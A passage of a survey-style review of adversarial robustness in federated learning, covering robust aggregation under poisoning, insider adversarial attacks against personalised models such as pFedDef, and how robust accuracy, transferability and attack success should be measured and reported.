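Without attackers, the trimmed mean and Bulyan did not reduce robustness. Under attack, the trimmed mean lost five points of clean accuracy and 47 points of robust accuracy, so an operator who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed most of the damage. The 46.20% robust accuracy overstates the protection, because it is the best value reached during training and robustness soon fell further. Bulyan held up better, and Zizzo and colleagues conclude that it was the only rule to offer meaningful protection. But it faced half as many attackers, so the test does not show that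 it would beat the trimmed mean against the same number.

Krum failed in a different way, because an attacker whose update it selects decides what the next global model is. Zizzo and colleagues designed an attack that makes the model *look* robust, using an old and discredited defence called defensive distillation:

1. The attacker trains the received model on its own data, dividing the model's output scores by a "temperature" of 100 before turning them into probabilities.
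2. It uses this model to relabel its data with probabilities instead of single answers.
3. It starts again from the global model and trains on the new labels, again at temperature 100. It changes only the layer with the fewest weights, because changing them all would make the update different enough for Krum to reject it.

A model trained at temperature 100 needs score differences 100 times as large as usual to be confident. At test time the temperature returns to 1, so a difference that would normally be 5 is 500, and the probability of every wrong answer rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

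In the standard PGD test, the poisoned model had 81.99% accuracy, slightly better than an honest Krum model. Scaling its scores back down before computing gradients reduced its accuracy under attack to 0.29%. The poisoning did not work on the trimmed mean or Bulyan, which mix values from several clients and so blur the precise weights it needs. It also lowered clean accuracy by nine points, which might alert an operator who knew what to expect. A server that checks robustness with PGD alone would approve this model, so the choice of test attack affects security.

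*Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021), by some of the same researchers, considers rounds in which every selected client is malicious. No rule that compares updates can help in such rounds, so the server checks each new model by abstract interpretation, which calculates how far a network's outputs can change over a whole region of inputs. The calculation doesn't use gradients, so an attacker cannot defeat it just by hiding them. The researchers reported that the check preserved robustness even against an attacker who knew about it.

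Lorica's aggregation step includes a filter for malicious clients. The server groups clients with similar adapter matrices and takes the coordinate-wise median of each group as its centre. It drops any client that is much further from the centre than is typical for its group. Comparing clients only within groups is meant to protect honest clients with unusual data, whom a single filter for all clients might reject. In a preliminary experiment, Qi and colleagues found that a label-flipping client's matrices overlapped with those of honest clients with skewed data.

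Qi and colleagues tested the filter with 5% to 15% of clients malicious, using label flipping and the fake-client attack *MPAF*. Lorica kept higher clean and robust accuracy than Sylva with median or trimmed-mean aggregation, and its lead grew with the number of attackers. But with 15 clients, 15% is only about two attackers. Lorica and Sylva also differ in more than their aggregation, so the filter may not explain all of the lead. Neither attack targeted the filter or faked robustness as the distillation attack does. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who cooperate or imitate honest updates might get past the filter.

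## Participants who craft adversarial examples against other participants

Federated adversarial training usually gives every client the same robust model, so a dishonest client has an exact copy of the model it wants to fool. In the spam-filter example from Kim and colleagues, the spammer can send honest updates throughout training, so a robust aggregation rule has no malicious updates to reject. *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023) describes a more lucrative case, in which an attacker alters a scan so that an insurer's model detects a tumour and approves a claim. The paper adds that hospitals in a federation often standardise their images, which makes their data more alike and helps adversarial examples transfer.

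### Insiders and outsiders

Kim and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients and trained a small image network for 150 rounds. They compared plain averaging, local training without collaboration, and FedEM, a form of personalised federated learning. They then repeated the comparison with adversarial training and called the adversarially trained version of FedEM *pFedDef*.

Every client attacked every other client with ten steps of PGD, using perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 4.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 2.6 times the largest L2 norm possible under the usual limit of 8/255 per value. The outsider ran the same attack on a substitute model, trained by federated averaging with a different random seed.

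| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against insiders | Accuracy against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Local training | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Averaging, adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Local training, adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |

Without adversarial training, insiders had little advantage, because the outsider's examples already fooled the averaged model 98% of the time. Adversarial training stopped most of the outsider's examples but far fewer of the insiders'. The outsider's substitute model was trained with plain averaging, so it probably had weaknesses that the adversarially trained model no longer shared, while an insider could search the adversarially trained model itself for weaknesses. An outsider who adversarially trained its substitute might do better than the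 one in the table.

Locally trained models lost little accuracy under attack, but they already misclassified 62% of clean images. The attackers also used their own images, so a victim could misclassify some of these images simply because it had seen few examples of their classes.

Kim and colleagues report that pFedDef improves robustness against insiders by at least 60%, a figure that the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) repeats. This is a relative improvement; on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 30% to 48%, so insiders still succeeded more than half the time.

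On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, pFedDef raised accuracy against insiders from 18% to 35%, and on the 100-class CIFAR-100 from 7% to 16%. In a test on fake news articles, accuracy rose from 0% to 52%. But that attack changed the numbers a language model had computed from each text, and a real attacker would still have to find words that produce the changed numbers.

### FedEM's mixture of shared models

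Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2021) introduced FedEM in *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions*. They assume that every client's data is a mixture of the same $M$ underlying distributions, in proportions that vary by client. They also show that some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if clients can label the same inputs in arbitrarily different ways, collaboration reduces the labelled data each client needs by at most a constant factor, however many clients join.

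The clients jointly train $M$ models, called *components*. Client $i$ predicts with a weighted average of the components' outputs:

$$h_i(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_{i,m}\, h_{\theta_m}(x),$$

where $\theta_m$ are the parameters of component $m$ and $\pi_{i,m}$ is the client's estimate of the share of its data that comes from distribution $m$. Each round has five steps:

1. The server sends all $M$ components to the clients.
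2. For each of its examples, a client estimates the probability that it came from each distribution:

$$q_m(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{i,m}\, e^{-L(\theta_m, x, y)}}{\sum_{l} \pi_{i,l}\, e^{-L(\theta_l, x, y)}}.$$

3. The client sets $\pi_{i,m}$ to the average of $q_m$ over its examples.
4. It trains every component on its data, giving each example the weight $q_m$, and returns all the components.
5. The server averages each component separately.

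Suppose a client gives two components weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their losses on one picture are 0.2 and 1.6. The probabilities are then 0.86 and 0.14, so the picture mostly trains the first component, which already handles it well.

FedEM multiplies each client's computation and communication by about $M$, the number of components. Marfoq and colleagues used three components, as Kim and colleagues did, and found little benefit from more. In Marfoq and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 with 80 clients, FedEM reached 84.3% accuracy and averaging reached 78.2%. In Kim and colleagues' test, averaging was 17 points ahead. Both groups used the same type of network, and Kim and colleagues do not explain the reversal, so it is uncertain how much personalisation reduces accuracy.

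FedEM also gives an insider more information about other clients' models than the phrase "a different model for each client" suggests. Every client receives every component in step 1, so the victim's model differs from the attacker's only in its mixture weights. With three components, the attacker doesn't know two numbers, since the weights add up to one. Clients don't share these weights, but an attacker who has some data like the victim's may be able to estimate them by running steps 2 and 3 on that data with the components fixed. A newcomer to the federation finds its own weights the same way.

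### How pFedDef shares the work

In pFedDef, each client runs PGD against its own current model every few rounds and replaces part of its training data with the resulting adversarial examples. Training then continues with ordinary FedEM rounds on the mixed data. The operator sets a target share $G$ of adversarial data, which was 50% in the main test. Each client has a limit $R_i$ on the share it can generate.

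If some clients cannot reach the target, others with similar data make up for them. The method chooses each client's actual share $F_i$ so as to make the following sum small:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\,\sum_{i} (F_i - G)\,|D_i|\,\pi_{i,m}\right|, \qquad F_i \le R_i,$$

where $|D_i|$ is the number of examples that client $i$ holds. The sum measures how far each component is from its target amount of adversarial data. Every client starts at $G$, or at its limit if that is lower. The method then picks clients with spare capacity at random and raises their shares in small steps until the sum stops falling or the client reaches its limit.

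Suppose clients A and B hold only animal pictures, client C holds only vehicle pictures, and each has 1,000 examples. A lacks the compute to run PGD, while B and C can each run it on up to 70% of their examples. The target for the animal component is 1,000 adversarial examples, and B starts with 500. Raising B's share to 70% brings the total to 700. C stays at 50% because that exactly meets the vehicle component's target of 500.

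In Kim and colleagues' tests, this sharing improved robustness most when few clients had spare computing power, and it left clean accuracy unchanged. Raising $G$ above 30% or using more than five PGD steps brought little further gain, so clients could do much less computation than in the main test.

The calculation requires every client's mixture weights, which FedEM otherwise keeps private. If these leaked to another participant, it could reconstruct a victim's model exactly. A malicious client could also claim ample computing power and then train only on clean data. The method would still count that client's share of adversarial training as done and assign less to the other clients.

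### Local tuning, colluding attackers and flipped labels

A simpler way to make the models differ is *local tuning*, in which each client continues training the finished global model on its own data. When Kim and colleagues applied it to federated averaging with adversarial training, robustness against attacks from other clients rose to about the level of pFedDef. Clean accuracy eventually fell because clients overfitted their small datasets. Local tuning is a serious competitor to pFedDef because it requires only one shared model instead of three, but combining the two methods added little.

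Kim and colleagues also tested colluding attackers. They chose three clients, each with data from a different one of the three distributions, and averaged the perturbations that the clients made for the same image. Attacks on FedEM succeeded more often as more clients joined, but pFedDef withstood the collusion. However, an attacker doesn't need accomplices, since a single client already holds all three components. The attacker could also run PGD on many possible mixtures at once, which is likely to be stronger than averaging finished perturbations.

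In a poisoning test, 10 of the 40 clients scrambled their training labels. This lowered the clean accuracy of averaging and FedEM, while adversarially trained averaging and pFedDef were less affected. Kim and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had accustomed the models to abnormal data. But scrambling labels is a weak attack, so the result is little evidence of how these methods would perform against malicious clients that write their own updates.

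Robust aggregation, the usual protection against such clients, is hard to apply to FedEM because the server must combine three components. If only 4 of 40 clients hold much data from the third distribution, ten malicious clients could outvote them on the component for that distribution. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that, without robust aggregation, FedEM and pFedDef may be vulnerable to clients that send very large updates.

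### Does unlike data stop the attack?

If clients' models differ because their data differ, it should be possible to predict from the data how well an attack transfers between clients. Xiong and colleagues attempted this in 2026 for FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that adds the penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$ to each client's loss to keep its model close to the global one. Their theorem bounds how much the victim's and attacker's losses can differ on an adversarial example $x'$ that the attacker made on its own model $w_A$.

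The argument has two steps. The difference between the two losses is at most a constant $\iota$ times the distance between the two models. The models start each round from the same global model, and each local step moves them apart by an amount that depends on how much the clients' label shares differ. With $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ for the shares of class $c$ in the attacker's and victim's data, the result should be

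$$\big|L(w_A,x',y)-L(w_V,x',y)\big| \;\le\; \iota\eta\,\sum_{c}\big|p_V(c)-p_A(c)\big|\;\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} b^{\,l}\, G_l, \qquad b = 1+\eta(\gamma-\mu).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k$ the number of local steps, $G_l$ the largest gradient for any class on the attacker's model at each step, and $\gamma$ a limit on how fast gradients change as the weights change.

The theorem as printed contains two errors. It has a plus sign between the two sums, but its proof multiplies them. It also adds up the label differences before taking the absolute value, and that total is always zero because each client's label shares add up to one. For example, if the attacker has 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% ships, and the victim has 20%, 30% and 50%, the differences are −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Taken literally, the proof would show that any two clients' models are identical. Adding the absolute differences instead,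 which gives 0.6 here, fixes the second error. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) used this form in an earlier bound on how far federated training diverges from training on pooled data.

Even the repaired theorem cannot show that dissimilar clients are safe, only that an attack will transfer between similar ones. In a ten-class problem, a loss above $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ means that the model gives the right class a probability below 10%, so it must predict another class. If the loss on the attacker's model is 8 and the two models' losses can differ by at most 3, the victim's loss is at least 5 and the attack succeeds. If the bound on the difference is 100, the attack may or may not succeed.

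The bound also grows quickly with the number of local steps. If $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma$ exceeds $\mu$ by 10, then $b = 1.1$, and 100 local steps multiply a constant gradient by about 138,000. The proof assumes that pictures of the same class look alike on every client, and that attacker and victim started the round from the same global model. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who left the federation earlier, which Xiong and colleagues' threat model allows.

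Their experiments give some support to the idea. They trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN's house numbers, with 10 or 100 clients. Attacks succeeded less often as the distance between the two models grew. The gap between the attacker's and victim's losses grew with the difference in their label shares, measured in the repaired form. The rank correlations were only moderate, just over 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets.

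Label skew alone did not protect clients in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, where the accuracy of undefended models under attack was below 1% whether or not the data were IID. The paper says that attacks on these models were slightly less effective when the data were non-IID, but accuracies this low cannot show such a difference.

Their defence combines adversarial training with an input filter. The filter uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, to break each image into a sum of simple patterns. It then multiplies the strength of each pattern by a learned number, with the aim of weakening the patterns that adversarial perturbations exploit. The filter raised accuracy under attack by 1 to 9 percentage points compared with adversarial training alone. The largest gains came on non-IID CIFAR-10 with the larger of two networks, where accuracy under one attack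 rose from 47.5% to 56.8%.

On the smaller network, adversarial training alone kept 84% accuracy under a PGD-like attack with IID data but only 49% with non-IID data. Non-IID data may make attacks transfer less well, but in this test it weakened adversarial training much more.

### Participants who never see the model

An operator can also keep the weights away from clients, as Google's newer Gboard design does during training. A participant then has only its own training data, but that can be enough to craft adversarial examples. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, Li, Gao and Wang (2023) had malicious clients supply honest updates, then train a substitute model on their own data and craft adversarial examples on it to use against the federated model. The federation had 100 clients with IID shares of CIFAR-10.

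The transfer rate was the share of images fooling the substitute model after the attack that also fooled the federated model, counting only images that both models had originally classified correctly. With one malicious client, the rate was about 3%. Starting from a model pretrained on public images and adding altered copies of the training images raised it to 36%. With three malicious clients and a stronger attack than PGD, it exceeded 80%. In a federation of ten clients, the rate with one malicious client was more than 60%.

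Attacks crafted on a centrally trained substitute model transferred less well when the federation had more clients, when their data differed more, or when the server averaged more updates per round. This gives large federations some protection, but an attacker can regain some of the lost transferability by training its substitute with federated learning too. A substitute trained on the clients' own data also worked better than one trained on similar data from outside the federation.

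### Making the copies differ on purpose

The server can also make the clients' models differ in ways that do not depend on their data. In *Fed-Safe* (Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen, 2023), the server trains the global model on adversarial examples and then adds separate random noise to each client's copy. In tests on medical images with three clients and no defence, an attack worked about as well on the other clients' models as on the attacker's own. At the largest setting on brain scans, an attack changed 27% of predictions on average across clients after ordinary adversarial training, and 15% when the noise was added. The noise did not help on tissue images, where the figures were 32% without it and 34% with it.

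A company that sells one model to many buyers has a similar problem, since one buyer can use its copy to attack another's. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) change each copy's parameters without retraining, so that an attacker's search finds different adversarial examples in each copy. On traffic signs, an attack found on one copy worked on another 0.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% when the seller trained the copies separately. The protection weakened gradually as more buyers colluded.

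Their attackers could only query their own copies of the model, whereas a federated client has the weights and may be able to undo the server's changes to its copy. It could also keep the global model from the last training round, before the server made the copies different, and craft adversarial examples on that instead.

### What the protection costs

On CIFAR-10, replacing adversarially trained averaging with pFedDef lowered clean accuracy by 14 points and raised accuracy on adversarial examples from other participants by 18 points. If all errors are equally harmful, the switch is worthwhile only when these examples make up more than about 44% of all inputs. If they make up 1%, a successful attack would have to do about 77 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake for the switch to be worthwhile. An attack may do that much harm when the model screens insurance claims for fraud, but probably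 not when it labels personal photographs.

The drawbacks of pFedDef depend heavily on the task. On CelebA, both methods had 78% clean accuracy, so pFedDef's main drawbacks were extra computation and communication, and a fall in accuracy against outsiders from 69% to 61%. On the fake news articles, pFedDef was 18 points more accurate even without an attack.

Newer personalised methods may offer a better trade-off, but their tests don't include attackers who are participants. Qi and colleagues found that clients got higher clean and robust accuracy when they shared only the small adapter matrices and kept their own final layers than when they shared everything. Their weaker type of attacker knows the public pretrained model but none of the fine-tuned weights. A participant would also know the shared adapters, and would lack only the victim's final layer and the few layers the victim tuned on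 its own data.

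## Measuring robustness when client models differ

When all clients share one global model, its robust accuracy is a single number for a given attack and perturbation size. In personalised federated learning, each client has its own model, so robust accuracy also depends on which client attacks which. Two researchers can therefore test the same federation carefully and report very different results.

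### What a researcher has to choose

A researcher must decide which model to score, whose images to score it on, which model the attacker uses to craft the examples, which attack to run, and how to combine the clients' results. Three of the studies already described made these choices differently:

| | Model scored | Test images | Examples crafted on | Combined as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues on DBFAT | Global | Shared test set | The global model itself | One number |
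| Kim and colleagues on pFedDef | Each client's own | The attacker's | Every other client's model | Mean over clients, with the standard deviation |
| Qi and colleagues on Lorica | Each client's own | Same mix of classes as the client's training data | The client's own model, or the public pretrained one | Mean over clients |

*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) tests models on two sets of images. It sets aside an equal number of images per class as a shared test set before dividing the rest among clients, and each client then holds out 20% of its own data as a local test set. Local accuracy measures how well a model handles the inputs its client normally sees. But an attacker can send other inputs, such as an altered picture of a ship to a client whose data are 90% cats, so tests against attackers also need the shared set.

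### One federation, four scores

Suppose clients A, B and C each have their own model. Each client crafts adversarial examples on its own model and tries them on all three. The table gives the accuracy of the attacked model, with invented numbers:

| Examples crafted by | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

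The diagonal, where each model faces examples crafted on itself, has the lowest numbers. From this table a researcher could report any of the following as "the robust accuracy":

| What the score describes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A typical client whose own model has leaked | Mean of the diagonal | 0.25 |
| A typical client attacked by a typical participant | Mean of the other six numbers | 0.54 |
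| The worst-off client, attacked by the participant most dangerous to it | Lowest number off the diagonal | 0.40 |
| The worst-off client whose own model has leaked | Lowest number on the diagonal | 0.15 |

Kim and colleagues report the second kind of score, which suits operators who worry about ordinary participants turning dishonest. An operator who wants to promise every client a minimum level of protection needs the third kind, or the fourth if attackers can extract models from clients' devices.

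Other reasonable calculations give different results. The mean of all nine numbers is 0.44, but it depends on the size of the federation, because the diagonal makes up 1/3 of the table with three clients and 1/40 with 40. Weighting clients by their data hides weak clients that have little of it. If A has 6,000 test images, B 3,000 and C 1,000, the second score rises from 0.54 to 0.59, mostly because C counts for little. A study with a single malicious client would report 0.50 if that client were A or B, and 0.63 if it were C.

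The table does not give accuracy against cooperating attackers. If A and B alter the same images and C's model has to classify both versions correctly, its accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 0.40, depending on whether the two attacks fool it on the same images. Finding the exact figure requires recording results image by image. An attacker outside the federation would add a fourth row, for examples crafted on a substitute model. Li and colleagues found that decentralised training and averaging make adversarial examples transfer less well, so that row may also depend on how the federation trained the clients' models.

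Publishing the whole table avoids having to pick one score, and a shared test set reduces the computation needed to fill it in. With 40 clients, the researcher runs the attack once on each of the 40 models, then classifies the resulting adversarial examples with the other 39. If the attack started from each victim's own images, the researcher would need 1,560 runs for the off-diagonal entries.

### When the model was weak to begin with

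Accuracy under attack counts every error, including those the model would make without an attack. In Kim and colleagues' test, locally trained models kept 33% accuracy under attack by other participants, compared with 13% for FedEM, but they had only 38% on clean images. In an extreme case, a model that answers "cat" to everything has a robust accuracy of 90% on a client whose test images are 90% cats, because no adversarial example can change its answer.

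Three further numbers would expose such a model:

- **Clean accuracy on the same images.** If the attacker starts from its own images, the victim's clean accuracy on those images is the right comparison.
- **The fooling rate**, which is the share of images that the model classified correctly before the attack and gets wrong afterwards.
- **The accuracy of always giving the most common answer**, which is 90% in the cat example.

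The fooling rate is also misleading on its own. Kim and colleagues' accuracies on clean and attacked images imply rough fooling rates of 13% for local training, 27% for pFedDef and 63% for adversarially trained averaging. Local training looks the most robust by this measure, although its models are wrong on most clean images. The measure also favours weak models because it counts only the images each model got right before the attack, and a weak model may get only the easiest ones right.

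Xiong and colleagues instead define transferability as the difference between the victim's and the attacker's loss on an adversarial example, where a smaller difference means stronger transfer. This definition suits their theorem, but it can be misleading about whether the attack fools the victim. If an attack fails on both models, with a loss of 0.1 on each, the difference is zero, which counts as perfect transfer. If the loss is 12 on the attacker's model and 4 on the victim's, the large difference counts as weak transfer, even though in a ten-class problem the attack has fooled both models.

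### How far apart two models are

Two other measures compare the models directly, which can help explain why an attack transfers. The *inter-boundary distance*, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues, measures how far apart two models' decision boundaries lie. Starting from an image $x$ that both models classify correctly, the researcher moves in a straight line in a direction $d$ of length one, and records how far each model $h$ lets the image go before its answer changes:

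$$N_d(h,x) = \min\{\epsilon > 0 : h(x+\epsilon d) \neq h(x)\}.$$

The inter-boundary distance is the difference between the two models:

$$I_d(h_A,h_V,x) = \big|N_d(h_A,x) - N_d(h_V,x)\big| .$$

In the *legitimate* version, $d$ points towards the nearest image with a different label. In the *adversarial* version, it points towards an adversarial example.

*Gradient alignment* compares the directions in which the two models' losses rise fastest. With $g_A$ and $g_V$ for the gradients of the attacker's and victim's loss with respect to the input, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them:

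$$\cos\theta = \frac{\langle g_A, g_V\rangle}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_V\rVert}.$$

The reason it matters is that a small step of length $\epsilon$ along the attacker's gradient raises the victim's loss by about $\epsilon\,\lVert g_V\rVert\cos\theta$. If the gradients are at right angles, the step does nothing to the victim. Kim and colleagues report alignment on a reversed scale, where 0 means identical directions and higher values mean less alignment. On CIFAR-10 they found:

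| Training method | Legitimate distance | Adversarial distance | Gradient alignment (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with or without adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local training | 24.2 | 24.0 | 1.31 |
| FedEM | 6.8 | 4.5 | 0.78 |
| Local training, adversarial training | 26.6 | 33.3 | 1.29 |
| pFedDef | 8.8 | 32.7 | 0.85 |

The distances are in the same units as the attack's limit of 4.5. Adversarial training, which pFedDef adds to FedEM, hardly changed the legitimate distance, so the clients' models still classify ordinary images similarly. It increased the adversarial distance sevenfold, which fits the drop in successful attacks between clients.

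Gradient alignment hardly changed. The values, 0.78 and 0.85, look like angles in radians, or about 45 and 49 degrees. If so, a small step along the attacker's gradient would raise the victim's loss 71% and 66% as much, respectively, as an equal step along the victim's own gradient. pFedDef's protection would then come less from increasing the angle between the gradients than from moving the decision boundaries, and perhaps from shrinking the victim's gradient, which the angle does not measure.

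Neither measure can replace accuracy. Averaging has a distance of zero with and without adversarial training, but accuracy against attacks by participants was 0% in one case and 30% in the other. The distance also doesn't show which boundary is closer to the input. If the attacker's boundary is at 2.0 and the victim's at 2.6, a step of 2.3 fools only the attacker's model. If the positions are reversed, the distance is still 0.6, but any step that fools the attacker's model also fools the victim's. The measures are most useful for interpreting a low success rate. If the models are close together and their gradients are aligned, the attack was probably too weak, and a better one might succeed.

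### Average attack or worst attack

The choice of attack can change measured robustness as much as the choice of clients. In their main comparison of federated algorithms, Zhang and colleagues averaged robust accuracy over four attacks: the one-step fast gradient sign method, PGD, PGD with momentum, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which raises a wrong class's score relative to the right one's. Standard adversarial training on IID data reached 31.95% on this average, but 22.09% under AutoAttack in a separate set of runs from the same paper with almost the same clean accuracy. Much of the difference probably arises because the average gives the weak one-step attack as much weight as the strongest.

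An attacker can try every attack on every image, so the strictest score counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose a model correctly classifies 30 of 100 images under PGD and 28 under Carlini–Wagner, but only 22 images are in both groups. The average accuracy across the two attacks is 29%, the accuracy under the stronger attack is 28%, and the image-by-image score is 22%.

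AutoAttack keeps score in this last way. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four components:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss based on a ratio of score differences.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
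- Square Attack, which alters random square patches and needs no gradients.

The same paper attributes AutoAttack's popularity to this variety, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that the attacks have converged. The variety guards against models that only look robust. In the distillation attack by Zizzo and colleagues, for example, the poisoned model's scores were so large that the gradient of the ordinary loss rounded to zero. A loss based on a ratio of score gaps avoids this problem because multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change the ratio. With scores of 5, 2 and 1, the gap between the top two divided by the gap between the first and third is 0.75, and it is the same with scores of 500, 200 and 100.

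Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist also includes testing with attacks adapted to the defence, which AutoAttack cannot provide because its settings are fixed. AutoAttack is also better suited to the diagonal of the table of clients, where the attacker and victim use the same model, than to the rest. One of its attacks, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the attacker's decision boundary, and that change may be too small to cross the victim's.

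Attacks between participants therefore call for methods designed to transfer between models. Xiong and colleagues used a basic iterative attack and three such methods, VMI-FGSM, VNI-FGSM and DI-FGSM. VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM stabilize each step by using gradients from points near the image. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, so that the perturbation doesn't fit one model too closely. Kim and colleagues used plain PGD. Increasing the number of PGD steps lowered pFedDef's accuracy less than that of federated averaging or FedEM, but pFedDef might do worse against attacks designed to transfer.

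### Combining accuracy and attack success

Tests of poisoning face a similar problem, because a defence against backdoors has to keep accuracy high and the attack success rate low. In their benchmark FLPoison, Zhang and colleagues add the two together. For a defence, they calculate

$$\text{TDR} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + 1 - \text{attack success rate},$$

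where TDR stands for *targeted defence robustness* and the best possible score is about 2. The matching score for an attack, *targeted attack impact*, is the same accuracy ratio plus the attack success rate, since a good backdoor leaves accuracy intact. Only FLAME and Multi-Krum reached a TDR of about 1.75. The best defences scored about 1.8 on IID data and about 1.6 on non-IID data.

A TDR of 1.6 could mean unchanged accuracy with a backdoor that works 40% of the time, or a backdoor that never works in a model that has lost 40% of its accuracy. On MNIST, Krum averaged 88.4% accuracy and a 29.1% attack success rate, while DeepSight averaged 96.1% and 35.7%. With 95.1% as the accuracy without attack, their scores are similar, at 1.64 and 1.65. The operators of a traffic-sign model and a keyboard would probably choose differently between them.

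A useless model can even have a higher sum than a working one. A CIFAR-10 model that gives every image the same label, triggered or not, has 10% accuracy. If that label isn't the attacker's target, the model scores about 1.14, while a model with full accuracy and a backdoor that always works scores 1.0. The two numbers are therefore more informative when reported separately.

The attack success rate also needs a baseline. If the test includes images that already belong to the attacker's target class, a perfect model with ten equally common classes has a "success rate" of 10%. Measuring the rate on a model that nobody attacked provides this baseline. When clients have their own models, the spread across clients is needed too, since an average of 30% over ten clients could mean that the backdoor works 30% of the time for everyone, or all the time for three clients and never for the rest.

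### Worst cases in recent poisoning tests

FLPoison averages results over attacks, but several newer papers report results under the worst attack. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) compares defences under the strongest attack against each. *ProDiGy* (2025) does something similar on CIFAR-10 with three malicious clients among ten. On IID data, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum each had a worst-case accuracy of about 80%. On non-IID data, the baseline defences in *ProDiGy* often did no better than guessing.

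Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, go furthest. They run seven attacks with five random seeds, which are repeated runs that differ only in their random choices, and take the lowest accuracy for each seed. They also report accuracy for the worst-off 10% of clients. For FLTrust on CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients added to ten honest ones in each round, the results were:

| Measure | Accuracy |
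|---|---|
| No attack | 81.3% |
| Average over the seven attacks | 67.3% |
| Worst attack | 43.8% |
| Worst attack, worst-off 10% of clients | 30.5% |

All four numbers describe the same defence in the same federation. Taking the minimum across attacks for each seed is stricter than averaging each attack over the seeds and then picking the lowest average. The proposed method's lowest average for any attack was 77.7%, but its worst-case score was 73.9% because different attacks did the most damage in different runs.

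Sun and colleagues average accuracy over the last ten rounds, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues' measure would in effect have replaced a collapsed run's result with its best earlier one. But Sun and colleagues' averages include only the runs that finished. On AGNews, a set of news articles, one of the five runs of their own method did not finish under sign flipping, so its score of 77.8% covers the other four. Leaving out unfinished runs can make a method that sometimes fails completely look good, so readers need the number of finished runs, which the paper gives.

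### Clients and classes that an average hides

The last two rows of the FLTrust results come from a single global model, so the clients differ only in their data. Khan and colleagues found the same effect with the trimmed mean on FEMNIST. Without an attack, global accuracy was 82% and clients' individual accuracies clustered around it. Under attack, global accuracy fell to 66%, and most clients' accuracies were below that.

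Accuracy over all test images can be higher than most clients' accuracy if a few clients with many images do well. For example, if one client has 800 test images and 72% accuracy, and two others have 100 images each and 42% accuracy, the accuracy over all images is 66%, while the mean over clients is 52%.

Khan and colleagues also measured each client's accuracy after repairing the model with FedRecover. The repair raised global accuracy from 66% to 74%, but most clients remained below 74%. When the server missed half the malicious clients and wrongly removed half the honest ones, every client ended up below 66%.

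Averages can hide classes in the same way. To test this, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class except one, leaving 5,000 images of that class and 500 of each of the others. They compared the result with a balanced dataset, again using the trimmed mean:

| | Balanced, no attack | Balanced, attack | Imbalanced, no attack | Imbalanced, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
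| Overall accuracy | 70.8% | 42.7% | 68% | 48% |
| Mean of the ten classes' accuracies | 70.8% | 42.7% | 52% | 27% |
| Accuracy on the large class | 75.8% | 17.3% | 86.2% | 64.3% |

The model trained on imbalanced data had higher overall accuracy under attack than the balanced one, 48% against 42.7%, but it did much worse on mean per-class accuracy, with 27%. The large class accounts for the difference between the two measures. The other nine classes averaged about 23% under attack, so the model would usually have been wrong for a client whose data came mostly from those classes.

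The worst client's accuracy can be low by chance. If each of 100 clients has 100 test images and every model has a true accuracy of 50%, the measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the lowest will typically be about 37%. Averaging the worst-off 10% of clients, as Sun and colleagues do, reduces this effect, but that average would still be about 41%. A gap between the worst clients and the rest is therefore evidence of unequal protection only if it exceeds what chance would produce with that many test images.

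Accuracy figures also do not show whether a defence causes the inequality by discarding some honest clients' updates. Sun and colleagues measure this by counting how often a defence rejects honest clients with a high loss. They study *q-fair* federated learning, which gives such clients more influence by multiplying each update by a power of the client's loss. Honest clients with a high loss then send unusually large updates, which a defence that checks only size may mistake for attacks. Their own defence, which also checks whether an update could come from some mixture of the known classes, rejected between 0% and 9.7% of these clients' updates.
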